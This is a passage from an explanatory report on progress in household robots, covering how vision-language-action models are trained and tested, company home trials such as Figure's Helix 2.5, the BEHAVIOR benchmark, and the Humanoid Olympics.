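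1. The robot takes pictures with four cameras, one facing forwards, one facing backwards and one on each wrist. It also reads its own joint angles, gripper positions, torso height and speed.
2. From these and the instruction, the model writes a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate".
3. From the subtask and the latest pictures, the model produces a short sequence of target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and target speeds for the wheels. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them in ten rounds until they form a usable movement.
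4. Basic motor controllers follow these targets, at a rate of 50 a second.
5. The robot takes new pictures and repeats the process. Once the plate is in the gripper, the next subtask might be "put the plate in the sink", and after that the model can turn to a cup.

The model chooses a new subtask less often than it chooses new movements. Black and colleagues write the two choices as a product of probabilities, which in words is:

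P(subtask and movement, given pictures and instruction) = P(subtask, given pictures and instruction) × P(movement, given pictures and subtask)

The last term doesn't include the original instruction, "put the dishes in the sink", so the arm follows only the command "pick up the plate". If the model wrongly chose "pick up the fruit bowl", the arm would reach for the fruit bowl, however clear the original instruction was.

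The formula also has no term for what the robot did earlier, so the model has to estimate from the current pictures how much of the job is left. That works for dishes, because a dirty plate on the worktop is easy to see. It would work less well for a bathroom cleaning product that has to soak for ten minutes, since a picture of a wet bath doesn't show when the soaking began.

The π0.5 robot has no separate software for planning a path or detecting collisions. If it steers its arm around an open cupboard door, it does so because the training data contained similar movements.

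Other robots divide the work differently. Toyota Research Institute's model predicts 16 steps of movement at ten steps a second, but the robot carries out only the first eight before taking a new observation, so it never moves for more than about 0.8 seconds on old information. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a three-layer system for the company's humanoid, which also has to stay upright. A slow layer interprets the scene and puts behaviours in order, a faster one sets joint targets 200 times a second, and the fastest handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

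### Where the training data come from

These models learn mainly by imitation. Engineers record a robot doing a task, usually while a person teleoperates it. They then adjust the network so that, given the pictures and instruction at each moment, it assigns a higher probability to the movement the person chose. Collecting this data is slow and expensive, so robot companies also train on whatever related data they can find.

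Physical Intelligence started with a model already trained on images and text from the web, and then trained it on a broad mixture:

- about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in around 100 homes
- recordings of robot arms fixed in place in a wider range of homes, since a fixed arm is lighter and easier to transport
- laboratory recordings of many kinds of robot, doing tasks from folding shirts to grinding coffee beans
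- robot recordings in which people had labelled each subtask in words
- web images with captions, questions and answers, or the locations of objects

Only 2.4 per cent of the examples in this stage came from mobile robots doing housework. The company then fine-tuned the model for housework. It left out the laboratory data, kept only successful recordings below a certain length, and added sessions in which experts talked the robot through tasks one subtask at a time.

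### Whether practice at many tasks helps with the next one

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Toyota Research Institute's TRI LBM Team (2025) tested whether training a robot model on many tasks is worth the effort. The team trained a broad model on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations from more than 500 of the institute's own tasks and from public collections. For each test task, the team fine-tuned a copy of the broad model and compared it with a specialist, a model trained from scratch on that task alone.

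The team ran 1,800 real trials in a laboratory and about 47,000 in simulation, normally 50 real or 200 simulated runs for each model, task and set of conditions. The people running the real trials did not know which model was controlling the robot, and the trials ran in random order. To give each model the same starting position, they laid a picture of the correct arrangement over the live camera view and moved the objects until the two matched. They recorded whether the robot finished the task and what share of the intermediate steps it completed. Other staff rechecked about 27 per cent of the real runs and disagreed with the original judgement of success in 2.31 per cent of them.

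On tasks included in the broad training, the fine-tuned model did better than the specialists overall. Its advantage was larger when the team changed the test conditions so they no longer matched the training data. In simulation, it did significantly better on 3 of 16 tasks under ordinary conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed ones.

The new tasks were long and fiddly, and included setting a breakfast table, slicing an apple and fitting a bicycle's brake rotor. The fine-tuned model finished significantly more often than the specialist on two of the five real-world tasks, and was ahead on four when scored by completed steps. The specialist never finished setting the breakfast table. A copy of the broad model fine-tuned on only 15 per cent of the breakfast demonstrations did better than the specialist trained on all of them.

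More variety in the broad training also helped. The team pretrained one version on a quarter of its own tasks, and others on half, on all, and on all plus the public data. When it fine-tuned each version on a small number of demonstrations, performance on five new simulated tasks rose with each increase in variety. The added variety mattered less when there were plenty of demonstrations of the new task.

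These results support a modest form of the widening view, that practice at many tasks makes the next one easier to learn. They do not show that a robot can do the next task without being taught. Without fine-tuning, the broad model was no better overall than the specialists, even on tasks it had been trained on, and it was worse in the real laboratory under ordinary conditions. The team later found an error in how the data was prepared, which may explain part of this. The team did not expect the broad model to manage the new tasks without fine-tuning, and left the version without fine-tuning out of the main comparison.

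Fine-tuning sometimes went wrong too. In a simulated task that involved turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 runs. The Toyota team made its tasks hard, aiming for success rates of about 50 per cent so that differences would show. Its success rates are therefore a poor guide to how well a household robot would do.

*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Robotics*, took almost the opposite approach and made each narrow task easy to teach. It split each task into two phases, with the robot first lining itself up with an object and then acting on it. This let robots learn from a single demonstration, where current methods often need hundreds or thousands. The workshop version of the paper reports 3,450 real trials comparing this method with the usual single-phase one. The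 final system also retrieves stored demonstrations when it needs them. According to the podcast RoboPapers, people taught a robot 1,000 everyday tasks in under 24 hours of their time, with as little as one demonstration each. Another 2,200 trials tested the system's abilities and limits, and it also worked with new examples of the objects.

Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 leaves about 86 seconds per task, which suggests that the tasks were narrow. That is enough time to show a robot how to open a drawer or put a cup on a saucer, but not how to clear a kitchen. The number of tasks also depends on how finely they are divided, since loading a dishwasher could count as one task or as forty. A thousand short tasks may therefore cover less of a cleaner's day than one might expect. Still, a missing skill would matter much less if a resident could teach it to the robot in a minute and a half.

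### How many homes a robot needs to learn from

Toyota's trials did not involve unfamiliar homes. *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence's summary of its own work, describes working in such homes as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. To measure the problem, Black and colleagues trained six versions of their model on household recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations, then tested each version in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. The robot had to put dishes in the sink, pack items into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed.

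Every version was trained on the same number of distinct examples, so the one that used 104 locations had far fewer recordings from each location than the one that used three. Any improvement had to come from the greater variety of locations.

Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. With 104 locations, the robot did about as well on the four chores as a comparison model whose training had included the test rooms. This suggests that a company doesn't need to record every customer's home before delivering a robot, though chores that vary more from home to home might require training in many more homes.

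The variety of homes was not enough by itself, since a model trained on the same 104 locations without the rest of the broad mixture did much worse. A model trained directly in the test rooms, also without the rest of the mixture, did much worse too. Further trials removed one data source at a time, with ten runs per task for each model. Leaving out either the fixed-arm data or the laboratory recordings significantly reduced performance, even though some of the laboratory tasks were unrelated to cleaning. Removing the web data made no clear difference to performance on the four chores, but it made the robot worse at picking out kinds of object that were missing from its robot training data.

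Black and colleagues then tested the robots in three real homes on putting items in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in a sink. Each task took two to five minutes, and they ran it ten times. They report consistent success, and the robot could also clean a whole kitchen or bedroom over 10 to 15 minutes. But their score gives partial credit, so a robot that puts half the dishes in the sink gets about 50 per cent. Three homes is also a very small sample. Even a perfect record in three homes would be compatible with failing in up to 63 per cent of homes, by the same method that gave an 11 per cent limit for 26 successful homes.

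### Learning from recordings of people

People do far more housework than robots, so recordings of people could ease the shortage of robot data. But these recordings are hard to use because a person's hand and a robot's gripper have different shapes and move differently.

Researchers at Physical Intelligence tried ignoring this difference and treated human video as though it came from another type of robot, using the 3D positions of the person's hands as the record of that robot's movements. They fine-tuned π0.5 on a mixture of human and robot recordings, then tested it on situations shown only in the human recordings, including one that involved sorting eggs. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that the human video nearly doubled performance in such situations, but only if the earlier robot training had covered enough different scenes, tasks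 and types of robot.

That condition matters for the widening view because, in this experiment, broader training added skills and, past a certain point, also let the model benefit from a kind of data that had barely helped it before. If the same is true of other kinds of data, progress in household robots could be slow for years and then speed up.

The amount of human data has since grown quickly. *EgoScale* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model trained on 20,854 hours of first-person human video, more than 20 times as much as earlier efforts used. After some further training on matched human and robot data, the model's average success rate on a robotic hand was 54 per cent higher than without the human video. The model's errors in predicting movements fell steadily as the amount of video increased, and lower errors correlated with better performance on real robots.

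Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, is collecting data on an even larger scale. More than 90,000 people a week contribute to Index, its dataset of human activity, which grows by about 35 minutes every second, according to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026). That is about 50,000 hours a day, more than twice the entire EgoScale collection. Figure's *Introducing Index* explains that automated filters screen the recordings for quality, analysts look for fraud, and software discards near-duplicates, rebalances the mix of tasks and adds captions.

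### Helix 2.5 in 30 homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure published the largest of these home trials. It tested Helix 2.5, a model pretrained on Index, in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data. The company's humanoid, Figure 03, had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed.

Figure fine-tuned Helix 2.5 for each chore on data from other places, so the robot did not have to work out what making a bed involves. The homes were new to the robot. So were the toys, towels and bedding, which an AI model and then people checked against the fine-tuning data to make sure none appeared there. The robot used the sofas, beds and folding surfaces already in each home.

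Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). The robot got no credit for part of a task, and if a person had to step in for safety, the trial counted as a failure. 박정환 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a post on a Korean developers' forum, copies the results for each task from Figure's chart:

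| Task | Requirement for success | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with one minute allowed per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Towels | All four folded and in a basket, with three minutes allowed per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Bed | Two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place and the duvet flat, with one minute allowed per pillow and per side | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
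| Total | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives 9 per cent for the model without Index, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3 per cent. The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.

The two models had the same design, fine-tuning data and tests, and the evaluations were blind, so Index very probably caused the rise in the success rate from 8 to 56 per cent. But the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of Index, because the other model started from random numbers, with no broad training. The previous version, Helix 02, had started from a model trained on images and text. A comparison with a model that started that way would show how much recordings of people add to the broad data that robot companies already use.

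Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 model that had trained for one of the chores in the same place where it was tested. In homes where it had not trained, Helix 2.5 matched that model's success rate with half as much fine-tuning data.

No single test chore makes up more than 1.90 per cent of Index, which Figure cites as evidence that the model did not simply rehearse the test. This is reasonable evidence, but even a small share of Index can include a lot of practice at a chore such as making beds. At the current rate, 1.90 per cent of one day's recordings would be about 950 hours, more than double all the mobile-robot housework used to train π0.5. The earlier worry that a company might reach the housecleaning milestone through volume of recordings therefore still applies, although Index is much broader than an archive of cleaning.

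The scoring rule has a large effect on how good the robot looks. If its chance of success is the same for each toy and does not depend on the others, it would need to succeed with about 94 per cent of individual toys to clear all 14 in 40 per cent of trials, because 0.94 to the power of 14 is roughly 0.4. Under the partial-credit rule that Black and colleagues used, the same robot could score about 94 per cent. The equivalent figure for towels is 89 per cent, so the robot may have been more reliable with a single toy than with a single towel, even though tidying had the lowest success rate. A fairly small improvement, to 99 per cent per toy, would let the robot clear the room in 87 per cent of trials.

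The robot's chance of success also falls when it has several chores to do. If success at one chore did not affect another, the robot would both tidy the living room and make the bed in about 27 per cent of visits, and do all three chores in about 17 per cent. Some homes are probably easier than others for every chore, which would raise these figures a little. A full clean would involve several more chores, including cleaning the bathroom.

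The tasks were also easier than the corresponding parts of a cleaner's job. Every toy went into the same basket, so the task did not require finding the right place for each one. The robot straightened the bedding but did not change the sheets.

It was also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) noted that the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels in Figure's video. A person could do it in one or two minutes. In the same video, when the robot failed to grasp the last item in a living room, it changed its angle and tried again. Figure reports similar recoveries elsewhere, including one in which a robot walked around a bed to correct a badly placed fold, and attributes them to the training on human recordings.

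Figure also tried to predict how much more data would help. It trained four models on portions of Index, with the largest portion eight times the size of the smallest, and measured their errors in predicting movements from recordings they had not trained on. Before training the model on the largest portion, Figure forecast its error from the results of the others. The forecast missed by 0.54 per cent of the total change in error across the range. This makes further improvement likely as Index grows. The result doesn't show how soon a robot will make 99 beds out of 100, because finished chores may not rise as steadily as prediction error falls.

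### Which kinds of transfer each study tested

These studies tested less transfer than their results may suggest. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025), for example, one model attempted 20 varied tasks, such as folding trousers and opening a glasses case, without fine-tuning for any of them. This experiment tested breadth but not transfer to new tasks, because the researchers took all 20 tasks from the model's own training data. Without further specialised training, the model still had difficulty with some of the most delicate tasks, such as inserting a shoelace.

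| Study | New homes | New objects | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's comparison | No | In some trials with altered conditions | Yes, after fine-tuning on each task |
| π0.5 | Yes, three real homes and several mock rooms | Yes, including unfamiliar kinds | No |
| Helix 2.5 | Yes, 30 real homes | Yes, but of familiar kinds | No |
| *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* | Not the aim | Yes, but of familiar kinds | Yes, after one or more demonstrations of each |

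The π0.5 entry for new tasks needs explaining because Black and colleagues write that, with more training homes, their model starts to generalise to "task categories" missing from its training. The experiment they are discussing tested new kinds of object on the same task, which was to pick up a named object and put it in a drawer or sink.

None of these studies tested whether a robot could do a substantial new household job in a new home from only a verbal explanation, like one a resident might give a new cleaner. The human-video experiments came closest because they tested robots in situations that no robot had demonstrated, but people had still shown the model what to do.

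The studies also differ in how many chores a single model can do. π0.5 did all its chores with one set of learned settings, changing only the instruction. Figure fine-tuned a separate version of Helix 2.5 for each of its three chores. The three versions started from the same broadly trained model, which is an advance over training each from scratch, but in use they resemble three specialists. If Figure has to fine-tune another version for every new chore, Helix 2.5 is still some way from the kind of robot that would be strong evidence for general AI.

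### What company-run trials leave out

Trials have begun to replace demonstrations. Before Helix 2.5, Figure released a film of its robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that the company gave no error rate and did not say how many attempts the film had required. Viewers therefore can't tell from the film whether the robot succeeds every time or once in 50 attempts.

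Figure released a much longer film with Helix 2.5, showing about four hours of work. The film is probably a selection, because the 87 successful sets of towels alone would fill more than seven hours if each took as long as the one described above. The counts are therefore much better evidence than the footage.

The 420 trials took place in only 30 homes, or 14 trials per home. If all the trials were independent, the margin of error on the 56 per cent would be about 5 percentage points. If a difficult home made every trial in it fail, the margin would be closer to 18 points. Reducing that margin would require more homes, not just more trials in the same 30.

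A company also chooses what to test. Figure's three chores involve soft or light objects and no water, and a mistake with any of them does little harm. None resembles washing a wine glass or using bleach. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* lists other things a household robot would have to deal with, including children, pets, stairs and hot appliances. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), said that the company rented the homes for the tests, and its staff made the mess by scattering toys and rumpling beds. Real disorder includes things that testers might not think of, such as a half-finished jigsaw that should not be tidied away.

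Success rates also count all failures equally. Of the 183 trials that Helix 2.5 failed, one might have ended with a single toy still under the sofa and another with a person stopping the robot before it hurt someone. The research group Epoch AI assesses how a robot fails as well as how often, along with its cost and its speed compared with a person's.

Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Figure's trials measured one chore at a time, starting with a mess that staff had prepared and ending at a point defined by the rules.

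## Benchmarks and contests of household tasks

Figure chose the chores for its Helix 2.5 trial, wrote the scoring rule and rented the homes. Toyota and Physical Intelligence also designed their own trials, so nobody can fairly rank the three companies' robots by their published success rates. A shared test gives every entrant the same tasks and scoring rule. If the organisers also keep some test cases hidden, entrants can't tune their robots to those cases.

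### How BEHAVIOR scores a chore

In 2021, a team at Stanford University released BEHAVIOR, a benchmark set in simulated homes. Stanford HAI's *AI Experts Establish the “North Star” for Domestic Robotics Field* (2021) describes the first version as a catalogue of 100 everyday activities, including washing dishes, picking up toys and cleaning floors. The performance of people doing the same activities in virtual reality became the standard for judging robots.

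The catalogue later grew to 1,000 activities and became BEHAVIOR-1K. According to Bai, Chao and colleagues, who entered a contest based on it, BEHAVIOR-1K focuses on the everyday tasks that people most want robots to help with. These go beyond housecleaning. The 100 tasks in the 2026 contest include vacuuming floors and tidying a bathroom, but also hiding Easter eggs, cleaning a trumpet and installing a fax machine.

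Each task has a formal goal, which is a list of conditions that must be true at the end, such as each toy being in a box. The main measure is the Q-score:

Q-score = conditions satisfied ÷ conditions in the goal

A robot that puts five of six toys in the box scores 0.83, although it has not completed the task. If a goal allows several end states, the score uses the one the robot came closest to reaching. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* explains that partial credit gives a smoother comparison of robots than a count of finished tasks. Partial credit also makes the robots look better, as it did in the π0.5 trials, so the organisers' separate figure for fully completed tasks is more relevant to the housecleaning milestone.

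### The 2026 results

The first BEHAVIOR Challenge, in 2025, had 50 tasks. The 2026 edition had 100 tasks in seven simulated homes, and the organisers supplied 20,000 demonstrations totalling 1,950 hours. People recorded them by teleoperating the simulated robot, a wheeled machine with two arms. The time limit for each task was 1.5 times the demonstrators' average, down from twice the average in 2025.

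*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, The North Star, had a Q-score of 0.683 and fully completed 48.2 per cent of its attempts. The 2025 winner scored 0.260 and completed 12.4 per cent. A Huawei team, also called The North Star, came fourth that year with 0.120.

The new tasks account for little of this improvement. He and colleagues took second place in 2026, and in their own tests their system completed 38.1 per cent of attempts at the 50 older tasks, with less time allowed. It did slightly better on the 50 new ones. Their results for individual tasks show which chores remain difficult:

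| Task | Fully completed, out of 30 attempts | Average Q-score |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up trash | 30 | 1.00 |
| Putting dishes away after cleaning | 26 | 0.94 |
| Tidying bathroom | 19 | 0.87 |
| Tidying bedroom | 17 | 0.78 |
| Sweeping garage | 15 | 0.68 |
| Tidying living room | 6 | 0.62 |
| Vacuuming floors | 3 | 0.10 |
| Cleaning a patio | 1 | 0.03 |
| Picking up toys | 0 | 0.45 |
| Cleaning up a desk | 0 | 0.36 |

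Vacuuming, which narrow robots have done commercially since 2002, is near the bottom, presumably because this robot has to operate a separate vacuum cleaner. Partial credit can be misleading. With the toys, the robot met nearly half the conditions on average but never finished the job.

Much of the runner-up's success came from preparing for the contest's particular tasks. A single model trained on all 100 tasks succeeded in 21.3 per cent of attempts. The team then trained 17 sets of add-on parameters, each for a group of five or six tasks, which raised the rate to 26.9 per cent. It grouped the tasks so that no two in a group started in the same room, because the robot could confuse tasks that looked alike at the start. Further add-ons for picking, placing, opening and closing, along with settings chosen for each task, helped raise the final system's rate to about 41 per cent. This specialised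 preparation was sensible for a contest, but it makes the system's success weaker evidence about general AI.

On 60 tasks, the robot's successful attempts took 211 seconds on average, against 313 seconds for demonstrations by people teleoperating a robot. Teleoperation is much slower than using one's own hands, and the 211 seconds exclude the computing time the robot's model needed between movements.

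Consistency was a bigger problem. The team calculated that taking the best result from any of its earlier configurations on each test case would give a completion rate of 79.5 per cent. Picking the best of several attempts rewards luck as well as ability, but the higher rate suggests that the robot can sometimes do many tasks that it can't yet do reliably.

Another entrant's results show why the hidden test cases were useful. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by AutoLab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports a completion rate of 45.4 per cent on the public cases, but the official entry that used this method completed 32.0 per cent of the hidden ones. The developers may have improved the system after the deadline. They may also have picked the model that did best on the public cases, which would inflate the public score. The hidden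 cases were probably not much harder, since the runner-up did equally well on both sets.

### Why the robots failed

Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, reviewed failures on ten tasks that they had also reviewed the year before. Their team won in 2025 and came ninth in 2026, so the leading entries may have failed in other ways. Poor dexterity was by far the commonest cause, with around 30 failures in each year. Most often, the robot could not pick something up or put it down accurately. Doing steps in the wrong order caused about 7 failures in 2026, down from 13, and falling over caused between 4 and 5, down from about 7. (The team divided a failure with several causes equally among them.)

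Dexterity failures persisted partly because the robot's other skills had improved. Fewer attempts ended early in a fall or a wrong step, so more reached the parts that required difficult handling.

The order of steps matters because the robot learns from people who do each task in a particular sequence. If it skips a step, it may be unable to continue, for instance when it has to open a fridge with both hands full. Small changes in the home could be just as damaging. In the bacon-cooking task, 7 of the 10 test cases had the tray on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 centimetres below its position in all the training demonstrations. The team's Q-score on this task fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero. The lower shelf can't fully explain the drop, since the robot also scored zero in the other three cases.

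A single failed grasp often ruined an attempt, because the demonstrations contained almost no examples of people correcting mistakes. Even so, the 2026 model sometimes recovered, as when it dropped a beetroot, picked it up and carried on. Larchenko and colleagues had found that models trained on one task never tried to recover, while a model trained on 50 tasks tried tentatively. The model trained on 100 tasks tried more often and with less hesitation. This slightly supports the widening view, since breadth seems to have produced an ability that was almost absent from the demonstrations. However, the evidence is the team's impressions from reviewing attempts, and the 100-task model had also had more training.

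Engineers can also train robots to recover from failures. AutoLab and Anyverse gave a real coffee-making robot an add-on that used the record of its recent movements. After failing at one step with the coffee filter, the robot completed the step in 94 of 100 trials with the add-on, compared with 14 of 100 when it tried again without it.

### Language models at the controls

Larchenko and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, control the robot on 14 of the tasks that their own model did badly. Astra practised each task on training cases, compared its movements with the human demonstrations and wrote notes for itself. During the test it wrote short programs that set goals for the arms and wheels, and a conventional controller carried them out. Its average Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the team's model.

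The comparison favours Astra, because the team chose tasks on which Astra had done better in its own trials or on which the trained model scored about zero. A typical attempt by Astra took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars. The simulation paused while Astra was thinking, whereas a frying pan on a real stove would keep getting hotter.

In a broader trial by SenseNova, which He and colleagues cite, the same model attempted all 100 tasks and completed 37 per cent of them. Because it attempted each task only once, the margin of error is nearly 10 percentage points either way. Preparation and execution took more than 400 minutes per task. Still, a general-purpose model came fairly close to systems trained specifically on these chores. If that continues, better household robots may be more a result of progress towards general AI than a step towards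 it.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model gets five practice runs per task, keeps only its notes and code, and then faces ten new scenes. The best of nine models, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, as Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine could steer the robot through a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put a total of five dishes in the rack. In a separate experiment with a breakable dish, seven of the nine broke it at least once, despite having information that it was fragile.

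### What simulation leaves out

Simulated homes make large tests affordable. Larchenko and colleagues could run 1,000 attempts in about 20 hours for around $300, without breaking any real dishes. Their simulator, OmniGibson, includes liquids and soft objects and can represent food as cooked or sliced, but it has to simplify them. For example, a goal condition can record that a cap is clean, but a real cap may also come out soapy, misshapen or dripping. Real grease smears when a robot wipes it badly, and anything sticky on the gripper ends up on the next object it touches.

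The Q-score counts only the conditions in the goal, so a robot that knocks over a lamp on its way to the sink loses no points unless the goal mentions the lamp. The official test also ends as soon as the robot has met every condition, so the robot never has to decide for itself when a bathroom is clean enough, as a human cleaner does.

Sanjana Srivastava, one of BEHAVIOR's creators, called the move from simulation to the real world "a non-trivial thing" in an article by Stanford HAI. One measure of it comes from AutoLab and Anyverse, whose action model succeeded in 57.9 per cent of trials on 12 real tabletop tasks, with 20 trials per task, compared with 26.7 per cent for π0.5. The robot could evidently do useful things outside a simulator, but tabletop tasks do not require it to navigate a house.

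### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a test of 15 everyday tasks for robots, involving real water, grease and peanut butter, and filmed himself doing them in a silver costume. He wrote in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that he was disappointed by the first World Humanoid Robot Games, where robots had kickboxed, because people want robots to do their chores.

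| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob and go through | Go through a self-closing push door with a lever handle | Go through a self-closing pull door with a lever handle |
| Laundry | Fold a T-shirt that starts inside out | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt, after fixing an inside-out sleeve and fastening a button |
| Tools | Clean a window with a spray bottle and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Find the right key on a ring and turn it in a lock |
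| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange without tools |
| Wet jobs | Wet a sponge and wipe a worktop | Wash peanut butter off its own gripper | Wash a greasy pan |

Holson based the tasks on the limits of training robots by imitation, which then usually meant recording a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. He saw four weaknesses in this method. The person guiding the robot could not feel the forces on its wrists and had little control over the robot's individual fingers. The robot had no sense of touch, and its movements were accurate only to within 1 to 3 centimetres.

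He thinks robots could already fold towels because the task avoids all four problems. He meant his own tasks to involve those problems. Opening a door requires a hard twist and then a pull along exactly the right arc. Using a spray bottle requires one strong finger that moves independently, and a robot has to shift a knife in its hand before it can spread anything. Using the key requires precision, force and the ability to turn a small object in the grip.

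To win, a team had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take ten times as long as Holson had. IHMC Robotics won the first medal that October, for the round-knob door, with a time of 18 seconds.

Holson later told Scientific American that he had expected robots to complete some bronze tasks in the first month or two, silver and gold ones over the next six months, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half. In his original post, however, he had estimated that the dress shirt task was 3 to 10 years away.

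In December 2025, about three months after the challenge began, Physical Intelligence published videos of 11 of the 15 tasks, by Scientific American's count. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes ten tasks that it counted as successes, plus peeling an orange, which its robot did with a metal tool that the company acknowledged was against the rules. The company did not attempt the dress shirt task because its robot's gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

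On average, the robots had a success rate of 52 per cent and completed 72 per cent of the steps. A contest judged by video can hide this unreliability, because a team can keep filming until an attempt succeeds. With a 52 per cent chance of success per attempt, a robot has about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

Even so, Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of data to fine-tune its existing model for most tasks, and about eight hours for the sock. For comparison, it fine-tuned a model that had learned from images and text but had no broad robot training. That model failed every task and completed only 9 per cent of the steps. So this little data was enough only because the first model had already practised many other tasks, which agrees with Toyota's finding that broad training makes a new task easier to learn.

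Other companies soon filled some of the gaps. Sunday Robotics completed the rolled-socks task. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era's robot peeled the orange by hand, 35 per cent faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had with a tool, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026).

### Choosing milestones by intuition

Holson was right that robots lacked a sense of force, but wrong to think that the key and peanut butter tasks required one. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors. When a knife presses on bread, their wrist cameras show the blade bending and the bread flattening. Holson admitted to having "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

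His hardware predictions were more accurate. In his post, he expected the dress shirt to be difficult because a strong, dexterous hand would have to fit inside a sleeve, and this problem stopped Physical Intelligence. It may be easier to judge whether a hand will fit in a sleeve than what a neural network can learn from video.

The housecleaning milestone depends on the same kind of intuition. Yildirim told MIT Technology Review that cleaning several rooms would require a machine to understand its surroundings more fully. He was inferring an ability from a task, as Holson did with touch and earlier researchers did with chess. Robots may be able to clean rooms with less understanding than he supposed. A test designer who wants to measure a particular ability should choose a task that can't be done without it. To test touch, for example, Holson could have asked a robot to find a key at the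 bottom of a pocket, where a camera wouldn't help.

The Olympics also provide evidence about why chores lagged so far behind mathematics. Physical Intelligence largely blames a shortage of data, and the speed of its results supports that explanation, at least for short tasks. If the lack of a sense of touch had been the main obstacle, a few hours of video should not have been enough to teach a robot these tasks.

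### Household events at the World Humanoid Robot Games

The second World Humanoid Robot Games took place in Beijing from 22 to 26 August 2026 and placed more emphasis on practical work. The Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) lists 666 teams, 2,056 robots and 51 events, 21 of which were based on real-life scenarios. The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’* describes robots making beds, serving drinks and tidying rooms in the household contests. One humanoid stopped hanging up and folding laundry to collect a package that had arrived at the door, then went back to its task.

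The rules on autonomy varied by event. Huawei, a technology partner of the Games, told SBS that more than 40 per cent of events required robots to be fully autonomous. People may have been allowed to help in more than half of the events, and it is unclear from the figure whether these included the household contests. According to Humanoid Guide's *World Humanoid Robot Games adds Robot Home in Beijing*, robots in the office contest had to load printers, arrange meeting supplies and operate a shredder by themselves within 20 minutes, and lost points for mistakes or delays.

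The Business Times gives no scores for the household events, so readers cannot tell how often a robot made a bed properly or how many drinks it spilled. The athletics were easier to measure. Two robots ran the 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds, then hit a thick mat because they had trouble stopping.

### Listed tasks and open-ended ones

Publishing a list of tasks makes a contest fair, but it also lets engineers prepare for those specific tasks. BEHAVIOR entrants had 200 demonstrations of every task. Larchenko and colleagues' model receives a learned code for one of the 100 tasks instead of reading an instruction, so it cannot be given a new request such as "Tidy the bedroom, but leave the jigsaw alone."

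A fixed list also separates jobs that overlap in a real home. A cleaner who finds broken glass while picking up toys has to deal with the glass first and keep the dog out of the room. The 2026 challenge included picking up toys and clearing up broken glass as separate tasks, so a robot could learn to do each perfectly without having to recognize that the glass was more urgent.

Holson warned that a robot from the Olympics might fail if the table, lighting or sock were different. He estimated that each step towards handling such variety takes about ten times as much data, which would turn days of collection into weeks or months.

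BEHAVIOR's organisers could make their contest more open-ended without writing new tasks, because BEHAVIOR-1K has about 900 activities that the 2026 challenge did not use. They could pick 20 of these on the day of the contest, supply no demonstrations and give each robot only the instruction that a resident would give a cleaner.

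## Robots at work in homes and laundries

People already pay for robots that do housework. Those that work unaided mostly do one narrow job, such as vacuuming floors or folding towels. The best-known robot that cleans whole flats for money has a person steering it remotely.

### Robot vacuums

Robot vacuums and lawnmowers are the only household robots that people own in large numbers. Epoch AI puts their combined market at $10 billion and reports that it is expected to double in five years. Brooks counted 55 million cleaning robots from the Roomba's maker alone. These machines steer themselves once the owner presses a button or sets a schedule.

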